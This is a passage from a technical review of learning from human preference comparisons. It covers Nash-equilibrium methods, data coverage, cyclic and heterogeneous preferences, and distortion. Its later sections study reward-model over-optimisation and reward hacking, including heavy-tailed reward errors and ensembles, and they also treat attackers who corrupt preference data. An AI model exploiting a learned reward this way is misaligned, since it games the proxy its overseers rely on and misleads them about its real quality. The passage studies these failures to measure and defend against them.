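Munos and colleagues also trained language models to summarise text and used a larger model, PaLM 2, as the final judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat a model trained with a conventional reward model 60% of the time. They don't present this as proof that their approach is better, because the two methods used different learned judges and they hadn't tuned the settings carefully.

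### Pessimism about preferences

SPO and Nash-MD take the preference function as given. In the offline setting, the learner has to estimate it from n recorded comparisons, and an equilibrium of the estimate may exploit its errors. Ye and colleagues therefore extend pessimism to preferences. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Equilibrium Learning from Human Feedback, has three steps:

1. Find the preference function P̂ that fits the recorded answers best by maximum likelihood.
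2. Form a confidence set of every candidate P whose squared differences from P̂, summed over the recorded pairs, total at most ln(N/δ), where N is now the number of candidate functions.
3. Return the policy π with the highest worst-case payoff in the KL-penalised game, where the worst case is over all opponents π′ and all P in the confidence set.

Unlike FREEHAND, this algorithm doesn't need a reference distribution, because win probabilities have no free constant.

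With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's worst payoff against any opponent falls below the equilibrium value of 1/2 by at most

√(32 · C · ln(N/δ) / n),

where C measures coverage. With 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.05 and C = 2, the bound is 0.25 for 10,000 comparisons and 0.05 for about 250,000.

The factor κ is absent because the loss is a difference in win probability, not in reward. This doesn't make the problem easier, because a large loss in reward can correspond to a tiny loss in win probability. An exponential factor can also reappear inside C, as in Ye and colleagues' bound for linear rewards under the Bradley–Terry model.

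### Why the data must cover every opponent

Let π\* be the equilibrium policy. C is the largest value, over all opponents π′ and all candidates P, of

(average of P − P̂ when π\* meets π′)² / (mean of (P − P̂)² on recorded pairs).

The data must therefore be informative about π\* paired with every opponent. Game theorists call this unilateral coverage, because one player stays at the equilibrium while the other can play any policy. When preferences come from a reward function, covering the target policy and a reference is enough.

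A small example shows why it no longer is. Suppose the data compare only X and Y, which tie, and never include a third option, Z. There are two possibilities:

- X beats Z 70% of the time, and Z always beats Y.
- Y beats Z 70% of the time, and Z always beats X.

X is a von Neumann winner in the first case and Y in the second. X and Y each make up half of the data, but nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases. The safest policy chooses X and Y with probability 2/7 each and Z with probability 3/7. In either case, some option beats this policy 59% of the time, and more data of the same kind won't help. Neither case could occur if the preferences came from a reward function, because X and Y tie and would therefore have equal rewards, so Z would do equally well against both.

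Huang and colleagues prove that covering only the target policy can't be sufficient for general preferences. The condition is also hard to check because it depends on the equilibrium that the learner is trying to find, a circularity described in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026).

Ye and colleagues give a more refined bound, for which it is enough to cover the opponent that looks most dangerous to π\* under the pessimistic estimate, or another that looks nearly as dangerous, rather than every opponent. This helps if the uncovered opponents are clearly weak, but not in the example, where the uncovered opponent, Z, is the most dangerous.

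They doubt that even this kind of coverage is realistic for language models. Replies are long, and the reported probability ratios and KL divergences (see the previous section) are so large that C is probably enormous. They conclude that a learner is unlikely to find the optimal policy from a fixed dataset, and turn to collecting new comparisons. Their experiments test an online algorithm but not the pessimistic one. After three rounds of new comparisons, the online algorithm beat an offline baseline 78% of the time.

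### Is an unbeaten mixture the right goal?

The main argument for these methods is that they don't assume a reward function, yet still find the best option if one beats all the others. Preference models can also be more accurate than reward models. When Ye and colleagues trained both from Llama 3 8B on the same data, the preference model was correct on 94.8% of reasoning comparisons, against 87.8% for the reward model. The two were about equal on ordinary chat. Having both answers as input may make errors easier to detect, so the gain on reasoning doesn't show that the preferences were cyclic.

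A mixed policy can be hard to justify to the people it affects. In the first example, two patients with the same condition could receive different treatments because of a random draw, and one of them would receive A, which most judges consider worse than C. Dudík and colleagues acknowledge that a distribution may be a disconcerting answer. In practice, the mixtures are small. Among more than a million sets of search-ranking methods, most von Neumann winners included one or three methods, and none included more than five.

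Munos and colleagues argue that mixing replies is fairer to a diverse population. They describe three groups of people whose pooled preferences form a cycle. If the first group makes up 31% of the population and the others 34% each, a learner with a reward model always gives the first reply. If the first group grows to 35% and the others shrink to 32% each, it always gives the second. The equilibrium policy gives each reply about a third of the time in both cases.

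This argument depends on the cycle. If there are only two replies and 51% of people prefer the first, the von Neumann winner always gives the first, just as a reward-maximising policy does. It protects a minority only when some other option can beat the majority's choice.

Win rates also ignore how much better one outcome is than another. In the earlier example, policy B has twice the expected return of policy A but loses most of their duels, so A is the von Neumann winner. Choosing A is a mistake if the designer trusts the size of the estimated rewards, but not if the designer trusts only the judges' choices.

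### How often cycles occur

The extra coverage is worthwhile only if cycles are common enough to matter. In web search, Dudík and colleagues also found that Condorcet winners become rarer as the number of methods grows, but they used preferences from simulated users. Swamy and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which individuals made cyclic choices, while Munos and colleagues say researchers have long studied whether people have such preferences.

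Pooling can create cycles even if every judge is consistent. If three equal groups rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. But pooling alone can't explain the first example, where the three probabilities add up to 2.2. A consistent judge can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so pooling consistent judges gives probabilities that add up to at most 2.

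A similar effect can occur within one AI model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that cycles in a model's repeated choices can arise because different samples follow different orderings, each of them consistent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found fewer cycles in the more capable ones. On questions from Quora, the correlation between capability and the probability of a cycle was −0.67. Models that strongly favoured one position, such as the first option shown, were more likely to have cycles. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 on Quora questions but only −0.25 on work tasks, where it could easily be due to chance. Both papers study models' own choices, so their results are relevant to AI judges rather than human ones.

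A reward model can fit preference data poorly even when the preferences contain no cycles. Ye and colleagues suggest that typical reward models may be only about 70% accurate because preferences are too complex for the Bradley–Terry model. But if a judge follows that model exactly and every reward gap is about 0.85, even a perfect reward model predicts only 70% of the judge's answers.

*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) splits preferences into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part, and notes that a cycle appears only if the cyclic part dominates. In the first example, the margins around the loop are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, so the cyclic part is their average, about 0.23. If the cyclic part were only 0.1, C would beat A and both would beat B, which is a consistent order, although no scores would reproduce the margins exactly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026)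 builds this kind of separation into a preference model for training language models.

Chance can also produce apparent cycles. If three options are really tied, a majority vote on each pair yields a cycle a quarter of the time. Chance probably explains a cycle in the summarisation results, where the reward-trained model beat the self-play model 51.1% of the time, the self-play model beat one version of Nash-MD 50.1% of the time, and that version beat the reward-trained model 50.1% of the time. Another version of Nash-MD beat all 13 other models, so this cycle had no effect on which was best.

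None of these studies measures how often cycles occur in the human comparisons that developers use to train language models. Some of that data, such as the rankings used to train InstructGPT, can't show whether an individual's preferences form cycles, because a ranking can't contain a cycle.

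## How well human comparisons fit the assumed model

Cyclic preferences are one way judges can depart from the model behind the theorems. Most of the theorems also assume that judges compare total returns, that all judges share one reward function, and that every recorded answer is genuine. If one of these assumptions fails, a theorem may still hold with a larger error term. In worse cases, the learner maximises something other than expected return, and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

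### Total reward or quality of decisions

Robot experiments usually show judges short segments of trajectories. The standard approach applies the Bradley–Terry model to the partial return R, the total reward within a segment. It assumes that a judge prefers segment B to segment A with probability σ(R(B) − R(A)).

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a segment starts and ends. Let V\*(s) be the expected return from state s if the agent acts optimally from then on. In a deterministic environment, they define

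regret(A) = V\*(start of A) − R(A) − V\*(end of A),

and replace the standard model with

P(judge prefers B) = σ(regret(A) − regret(B)).

Regret here means the return that the agent gave up within one segment, not the regret of an online learner. It is zero if every action was optimal.

The two models can rank segments in opposite orders. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, a car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet when the segment ends. In another segment, a car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. With illustrative rewards of −10 for a crash and −1 for a scrape, the numbers are:

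| Segment | Value at start | Reward in segment | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The judge prefers the first segment 73% of the time under the partial return model but almost always prefers the second under the regret model.

Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid to find out which model people follow. Players earned 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. They also lost 1 or 2 points per move, depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Subjects recruited online learned these rewards as dollar amounts, practised the game, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments each. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 answers from 50 subjects.

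The average negative log-likelihood of held-out answers, where lower is better, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.57 for the regret model. The partial return model typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. This is partly because subjects could report no preference, and no model can score below 0.69 on such an answer.

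With about 20 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the partial return model did, but with about 180 or more, both always did. However, Knox and colleagues had collected some of the data specifically to help the partial return model, which did worse than a random policy when that data was left out.

If judges follow the regret model but the learner assumes partial return, the learner mistakes each action's advantage for its reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error. If every episode has exactly H steps, the error doesn't change the best policy, because the expected total advantage of a policy π is J(π) − J(π\*), which ranks policies in the same order as J. The theorems still apply if the learner's class of reward functions contains the advantages. But advantages depend on the dynamics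 as well as the rewards, so the class may not contain them, and the learned function may be wrong if the environment later changes.

If episodes can end early, the error can reverse the goal. Under the partial return model, comparisons of equally long segments can't identify a constant added to every step's reward, but in these tasks the constant can change which policy is best. If each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its destination, adding 2 makes the reward +1, and the best policy is never to arrive. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine which policies are optimal even in such tasks.

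The choice between the regret and return models matters less when people compare whole trajectories. If two complete trajectories start in the same state of a deterministic environment, their regrets differ by the same amount as their returns, so the models agree. They can still disagree if outcomes are random. For example, a judge who values good decisions may prefer a trajectory that skips the lottery to one that buys a winning ticket.

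The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes judges can recognise optimal behaviour. *SP3O* (2026) proposes an intermediate model in which judges only need to understand how the policy they are watching would continue. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead considers changing how people judge so that their answers fit the learner's assumed model.

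### Judges with different preferences

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as anything that affects the answers but is missing from the learner's data, such as the judge's identity. They prove that if the data contain all pairs equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry rewards rank the options by Borda score, which is an option's average win rate against the others.

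Suppose 60% of judges rank three options A-B-C, the other 40% rank them B-C-A, and everyone answers according to their ranking. A beats each of the other options 60% of the time, and B always beats C. The Borda scores are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, and the best-fitting rewards are about 1.24, 1.55 and 0. The learner therefore chooses B and predicts that A beats B only 42% of the time, although 60% of judges prefer A.

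Whether B is a bad choice depends on how strongly people feel, which these comparisons don't reveal. The table shows two sets of utilities that would produce exactly the same answers:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** majority | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Minority | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| **Case 2:** majority | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Minority | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |

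A has the highest average utility in the first case and B in the second. No algorithm can tell the two cases apart from comparisons, however many it has. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result, so the problem isn't specific to Bradley–Terry rewards. A designer who wants to maximise average utility therefore can't rely on a theorem that assumes a single reward function, however small its error term.

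Judges can also exploit the Borda rule. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 0.4 and the learner would choose A.

The fitted rewards can still rank options by average utility when judges differ in hidden ways. This holds if each judge's utility for an option is the average plus independent noise, with the same well-behaved noise distribution for every option. Problems arise when the distribution depends on the option, as it does when one group of judges cares much more about an option than another group does.

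To detect such differences, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that predicts a range of utilities for each reply instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some judges had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, with no label showing which criterion was used. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one on 25% of prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. Scoring each reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted range is a form of pessimism about disagreement between judging criteria rather than about missing data. It reduced the error rate on these prompts to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

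### How much average utility can be lost

The judges in the three-option example never make mistakes. If they made random mistakes, the learner would get some information about how strongly people feel, as it does with a single judge. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much this helps. They assume each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and compares options according to their own Bradley–Terry model, in which β sets how steeply the win probability rises with the gap in utility. An algorithm's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the algorithm achieves.

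If each person answers only one comparison, no algorithm can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited data. If people choose an option worth 0 over an option worth 1 only 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34.

The limit arises because the sigmoid flattens, so strong preferences count for too little. Suppose β = 4.6 and 18.7% of people value one special option at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special option at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority's preference is 10 times as strong, but its choice probabilities are only about 4.3 times as far from 50%. Every option therefore wins half its comparisons, and the data don't reveal which one is special, even though its average utility is 0.187, 2.3 times the others' 0.081.

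Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats, achieves the best possible distortion. The usual method, which fits one reward model, does worse. Its distortion without a KL constraint is at least about β for large β and at most of order β², and with a constraint it can grow exponentially with β.

In the exponential example, almost all comparisons pit reply a or reply b against a popular reply c, which the reference model almost never gives. The fitted rewards then rank a and b by how often each beats c. A tiny minority that loves b can make b rank above a, even though a has a far higher average utility. The KL constraint prevents the policy from giving c often, so it gives b instead.

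Oko, Ulichney and colleagues responded in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), attributing the exponential loss to a mismatch between the replies in the data and those of the reference model. For a version of the usual method that limits the size of the rewards, they find a distortion of order β · B in a representative range of KL penalties, where B bounds the difference between the logarithms of a reply's probabilities in the two distributions. If the distributions match, the distortion is of order β, the best possible up to a constant. InstructGPT was probably close to this case, since most of its comparisons used replies from imitation-trained models, one of which was its reference model.

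Extra information about the judges can reduce the loss further. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) propose an algorithm that gives different replies to different groups of users, which may overlap. It achieves Gölz and colleagues' optimal bound for every group at once, and the amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups and the inverse of the smallest group's share. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. However, the algorithm has to know which groups each user belongs to. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that, under a particular model of how people decide, judges' response times can reveal their average preference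 even if the judges are anonymous.

### How often judges agree

Human judges often disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites human agreement of 81% and 66% on two well-known collections of chatbot comparisons. Agreement looks lower when judges have more possible answers. In *SocialArena* (2026), three judges chose among four labels, and all three agreed on 39% of items, compared with the 6% expected from random guessing.

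Noise alone could explain both these rates and the limited accuracy of reward models. If every pair of research reports had a reward gap of about 1.57, each expert would choose the better report 83% of the time, and two experts would agree about 71% of the time. A model that always chose the better report would match a single expert 83% of the time, because only the expert's choices would be noisy. A learned model's accuracy could therefore exceed the agreement rate between experts, which the study treats as a practical upper limit.

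Asking the same person twice helps separate noise from lasting differences between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time, or 59% when their original preference was slight. The sample is small, but repeat agreement was no higher than agreement between different people in some of the other studies, so some of the disagreement between people is probably noise.

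AI judges are more consistent than humans, but not necessarily more accurate. *The Coin Flip Judge?* finds that AI judges agree with themselves 86% of the time and with each other 76% of the time. These figures would be about equal if all the judges had the same win probabilities, so the gap suggests lasting differences between models. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two AI judges gave the same answer 82% of the time and two humans only 44%, mainly because people differed over when to call a tie. Direct contradictions were rare among both AI and human judges.

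Combining AI judges doesn't necessarily correct their shared errors. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a majority vote of eight AI judges matched human answers less well than one small model trained on human preferences. AI judges can also produce cycles. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) finds at least one three-way cycle on 33% to 50% of documents, although each document's 16 summaries form 560 possible triples. A learner trained on an AI judge's answers will learn that judge's preferences, including any consistent errors.

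Some judging errors do little harm if the designer plans for them. When a judge favours whichever reply comes first, the designer can randomize the order. Averaging over both orders then gives a flatter link function that still rises with the reward gap, so the learner mainly needs more comparisons. But if one model's replies always come first, the learner can't separate the judge's bias from the quality of that model's replies.

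### Random errors and corrupted records

Random errors can also be harmless or serious, depending on whether the learner accounts for them. Suppose the judge answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. If the learner's model includes these random answers, it can use the correct link function, whose slope is 10% lower everywhere than it would be without them. The lower slope raises κ by about 11% and the number of comparisons in FREEHAND's guarantee by about 23%.

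If the learner doesn't account for random answers, it underestimates large rewards. In the earlier example, policy A always earned 1, and policy B earned 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. With random answers, a return of 10 wins 95% of comparisons against a return of 0. Using the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the learner estimates that, relative to 0, a return of 10 is worth only 2.9 and a return of 1 is worth 0.89. It therefore values A at 0.89 and B at 0.59, and chooses A, the worse policy.

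Deliberate corruption is harder to handle because the errors may follow any pattern. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can inspect the dataset and change any ε fraction of its records, both answers and trajectories. Its guarantees assume that rewards and dynamics are linear in known features.

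The learner first estimates the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which repeats two steps until the fit stops improving:

1. Keep the fraction 1 − ε of records that the current reward function explains best.
2. Refit the reward function to these records.

If the trajectories may also be corrupted, the learner filters out records with suspicious features, then chooses a policy with an offline algorithm that tolerates corrupted data. If the data don't cover every feature direction, it also uses a confidence set and pessimism, as in FREEHAND.

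The main drawback is that the guaranteed loss no longer falls to zero as the dataset grows. Suppose one trajectory beats another 73% of the time, and an attacker can change 5% of these answers. The observed win rate could then be anywhere from 68% to 78%, which corresponds to a reward gap between 0.76 and 1.27. More comparisons don't narrow this range if the attacker can also change 5% of the new ones.

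For large datasets, the remaining loss depends on coverage:

- If the data cover every feature direction, the loss is almost proportional to ε.
- If they cover only the target policy, it grows like ε^(1/4), so halving it requires 16 times less corruption.
- If they cover the target policy and also satisfy a second condition on its average features, it grows like √ε.

The constants make the last two guarantees weak in practice. To keep the true reward function in the confidence set, Mandal and colleagues allow the average log-likelihood per record to fall by 6εH√d, where d is the number of features, plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. With 20 steps and ten features, this slack exceeds 0.69 once about 0.2% of the records are corrupt. The set then includes a reward function that is zero everywhere, since giving every answer a probability of 1/2 lowers the average log-likelihood by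 at most 0.69. Under that function, every policy ties with the reference policy, so no policy's worst plausible lead over it can be above zero, and a pessimistic learner has no reason to depart from it. The learner also needs to know an upper bound on ε in advance.

These guarantees don't solve the problem of judges with different preferences, and trimming can make it worse. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot whose high-income users slightly prefer not to see information about grants, while its low-income users need it badly. If 20% of users have low incomes, everyone answers consistently, and the designer sets ε to 20%, trimmed maximum likelihood discards exactly the low-income users' answers, because they fit the model worst.

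## What happens when a policy is optimised against a learned preference model

To see how many comparisons the FREEHAND guarantee requires, suppose that returns range over 5 units, the squared coverage coefficient is 10, the logarithm of the class size is 100, and the leading constant is 1. The designer accepts a loss of 0.5, a tenth of the range. At this range κ, the largest inverse slope of the sigmoid, is about 150, so the bound requires

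C_r² · κ² · ln N / ε² = 10 × 22,600 × 100 / 0.25 ≈ 90 million pairs.

The rankings behind InstructGPT yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, and the robot experiments described earlier used 500 or 1,000. Even with 1.2 million pairs, the formula guarantees only that the loss is at most 4.3 out of a possible 5. This calculation also assumes that the logarithm of the class size is only 100. For linear rewards, that logarithm grows with the number of weights, and counting a large neural network in the same way would give billions.

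The theorem gives a number of comparisons that is always enough, but the method may also work with fewer. Most of the 90 million comes from κ², because the bound treats every pair as if it were as lopsided as possible. If the sigmoid were as steep everywhere as it is for evenly matched pairs, κ would be 4 and the same formula would give 64,000 pairs. Zhan and colleagues' lower bound in terms of trajectory coverage doesn't contain κ, so it gives no reason to think that the factor of 22,600 is unavoidable.

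However, the theorem applies to a pessimistic learner, whereas developers usually fit one reward model and train the policy to score highly on it. Experiments are needed to find out whether that works.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means that a policy's score on the learned reward keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls. Measuring this with people would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the reply with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

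They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a KL divergence from the initial model of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

- best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · ln d)

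The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β the later decline. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, equivalent to choosing among about 1,400 replies. The formulas imply that the gain falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

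Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. Four times as much new data helped substantially, but four passes through the same data were no better than one. A larger policy gained less gold reward because it started from a higher level, but the reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

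Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to replies unlike those in the training data. For example, longer replies may always be better among the recorded ones, so the proxy learns to score longer replies higher and keeps doing so past the point where extra length helps. In the terms of the theory, the comparisons don't cover the optimised policy. Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline, because if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent normal noise of equal variance, the gold reward would keep rising by half of every gain in the proxy score.

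Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that quality also rises and then falls in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how DPO's implicit reward departs from what people want as the KL divergence grows. This fits the earlier comparison with χPO, in which DPO's win rate fell from 56% after one pass through the data to 38% after four.

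*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a more extreme case in legal reasoning, where the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calculations while the true reward stayed near zero. However, the proxy rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The result shows what happens when a proxy is almost unrelated to quality, but it does not show how often learned preference models become that disconnected from it.

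### How the gain depends on the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible reply has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a random fraction p of all replies relevant. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

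σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The limit has two parts:

1. **Divergence.** For any t > 0, a policy within the KL limit can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 over one that chooses without knowing the rewards. The best choice of t gives σ√(2K).
2. **Data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy knows nothing about the others, so it can expect only an average reward from them. Even a policy that knew the rewards of all the compared replies could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM draws, which gains roughly σ√(2 ln(2pM)).

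The data limit grows very slowly with M. With p = 1, raising M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, increases the limit by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues also show that some datasets and policies achieve a gain of the same order as this limit, including when the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model.

The slow growth comes from assuming that one reply's reward gives no information about any other reply's. FREEHAND's guarantee improves quickly with data because a comparison of two trajectories also gives information about others with similar features. Real reward models fall between these two cases, and p only roughly represents how far comparisons generalise.

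In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. Each test used 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies each and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, which is not significantly worse than √(ln M), and it fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. The data therefore strongly support slow growth but are weaker evidence for its exact form.

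These peaks are also optimistic in practice, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find the best n. A developer who sees only the proxy score doesn't know when to stop increasing n.

### Low error on the data, high regret for the policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, discusses what a good fit to the preference data guarantees once a policy is optimised against the reward model. A good fit alone guarantees little. Suppose a reward model is exact for every reply except one, which it overrates by 10 points, and the initial model gives this reply once in 10,000 samples. The average error is then 0.001, and the reward model ranks at least 99.98% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-100 would almost never pick the overrated reply, but best-of-10,000 would pick it about 63% of the time if its score exceeds all the others. A policy that always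 gives this reply has a KL divergence of only 9.2 nats from the initial model.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimising against it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold model, with the others as proxies. For each pair, they compared the gain from optimising against the proxy with that from optimising against the gold model. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate proxies therefore tended to produce better policies, but proxies of similar accuracy could produce very different ones.

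For best-of-n, the most informative test of the preference model was how accurately it told middling replies from poor ones. For PPO, which moves the policy further, it was how accurately the model told the best replies from middling ones. A test set of mostly easy pairs can therefore miss the errors that matter under strong optimisation.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also proves that a reward model that ranks every reply correctly can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives the policy's replies nearly equal scores. With two equally likely replies, the first gradient step is proportional to the difference between their scores, so making that difference 100 times smaller makes the step 100 times smaller too. A less accurate model with larger score differences can produce a better policy in the same training time. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the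 learner finds the exact optimum.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

Limiting the KL divergence helps only if extreme errors in the learned reward are rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

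Suppose a policy produces an error above t with probability 1/t and otherwise behaves like the reference model. The extreme errors then add at least about 1 to the expected learned reward, however large t is. The KL divergence that this takes depends on how often the reference model makes such errors:

| t | KL divergence if the reference chance is 1/t² (heavy tail) | KL divergence if it is e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
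|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same extra reward with almost no KL divergence by relying on rarer and larger errors. Replacing 1/t with c/t makes the extra reward about c, for any number c, and the divergence still goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed error there are policies with an arbitrarily high learned reward, a KL divergence near zero and no more true reward than the reference model. They do not prove that training will find such policies. Limiting the reward model's output to a fixed range makes these policies impossible.

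If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty enough makes the true reward arbitrarily high. To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 sequences written by a language model looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed, although the evidence from random text was ambiguous for the larger model. They also searched for text with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence from this search in 1% of its outputs would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.

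So catastrophic failure through heavy tails seems unlikely for these two models. But light tails alone don't prevent over-optimisation, because the positive result also requires the error to be independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues consider the independence assumption false in practice, and the decline Gao and colleagues measured is hard to reconcile with it.

### Tests of pessimistic remedies

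The simplest approximation to a confidence set is an ensemble, which consists of several reward models trained from different starting points or on resampled data. The developer can average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

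−β · ln(average of exp(−r/β)),

where the average is over the ensemble and β sets the degree of caution. If three models score a reply 3, 3 and 0, a very large β gives the mean, 2, and a β near zero gives the minimum, 0. With β = 1, the result is about 1.0. Subtracting the variance divided by 2β from the mean, which is the usual disagreement penalty, gives 1.0 as well.

Taking the lowest ensemble score for each reply differs from FREEHAND, which finds the reward function least favourable to the policy as a whole and measures the policy against a reference. Each ensemble member has its own arbitrary zero point, so a developer has to centre the scores before comparing them.

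*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that combining an ensemble's scores cautiously can substantially reduce over-optimisation, particularly when labels are noisy. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of their 2023 study that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. One reason is that the members share errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes an experiment by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to the actual error, partly because all the members came from the same language model.

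Averaging five reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 reduces the typical error by only 8%. The typical disagreement between the models is less than half the size of a single model's error, so a penalty based on disagreement is too small, and it is zero where all the models make the same mistake.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives less weight to a reward when members of the ensemble disagree, and also when human annotators disagree. As with OPRIDE's discount factor, this is cautious only if rewards are positive.

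In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the explicit KL penalty slowed the policy's movement away from the initial model but did not change the gold reward at any given KL divergence. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that more conservative offline training can increase reward hacking when the model continues to learn online against an imperfect reward. A developer therefore can't assume that a cautious starting point makes later optimisation safe. The result is consistent with the offline theorems, which cover the policy the algorithm returns but not further training of that policy.

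### Good results from wrong rewards

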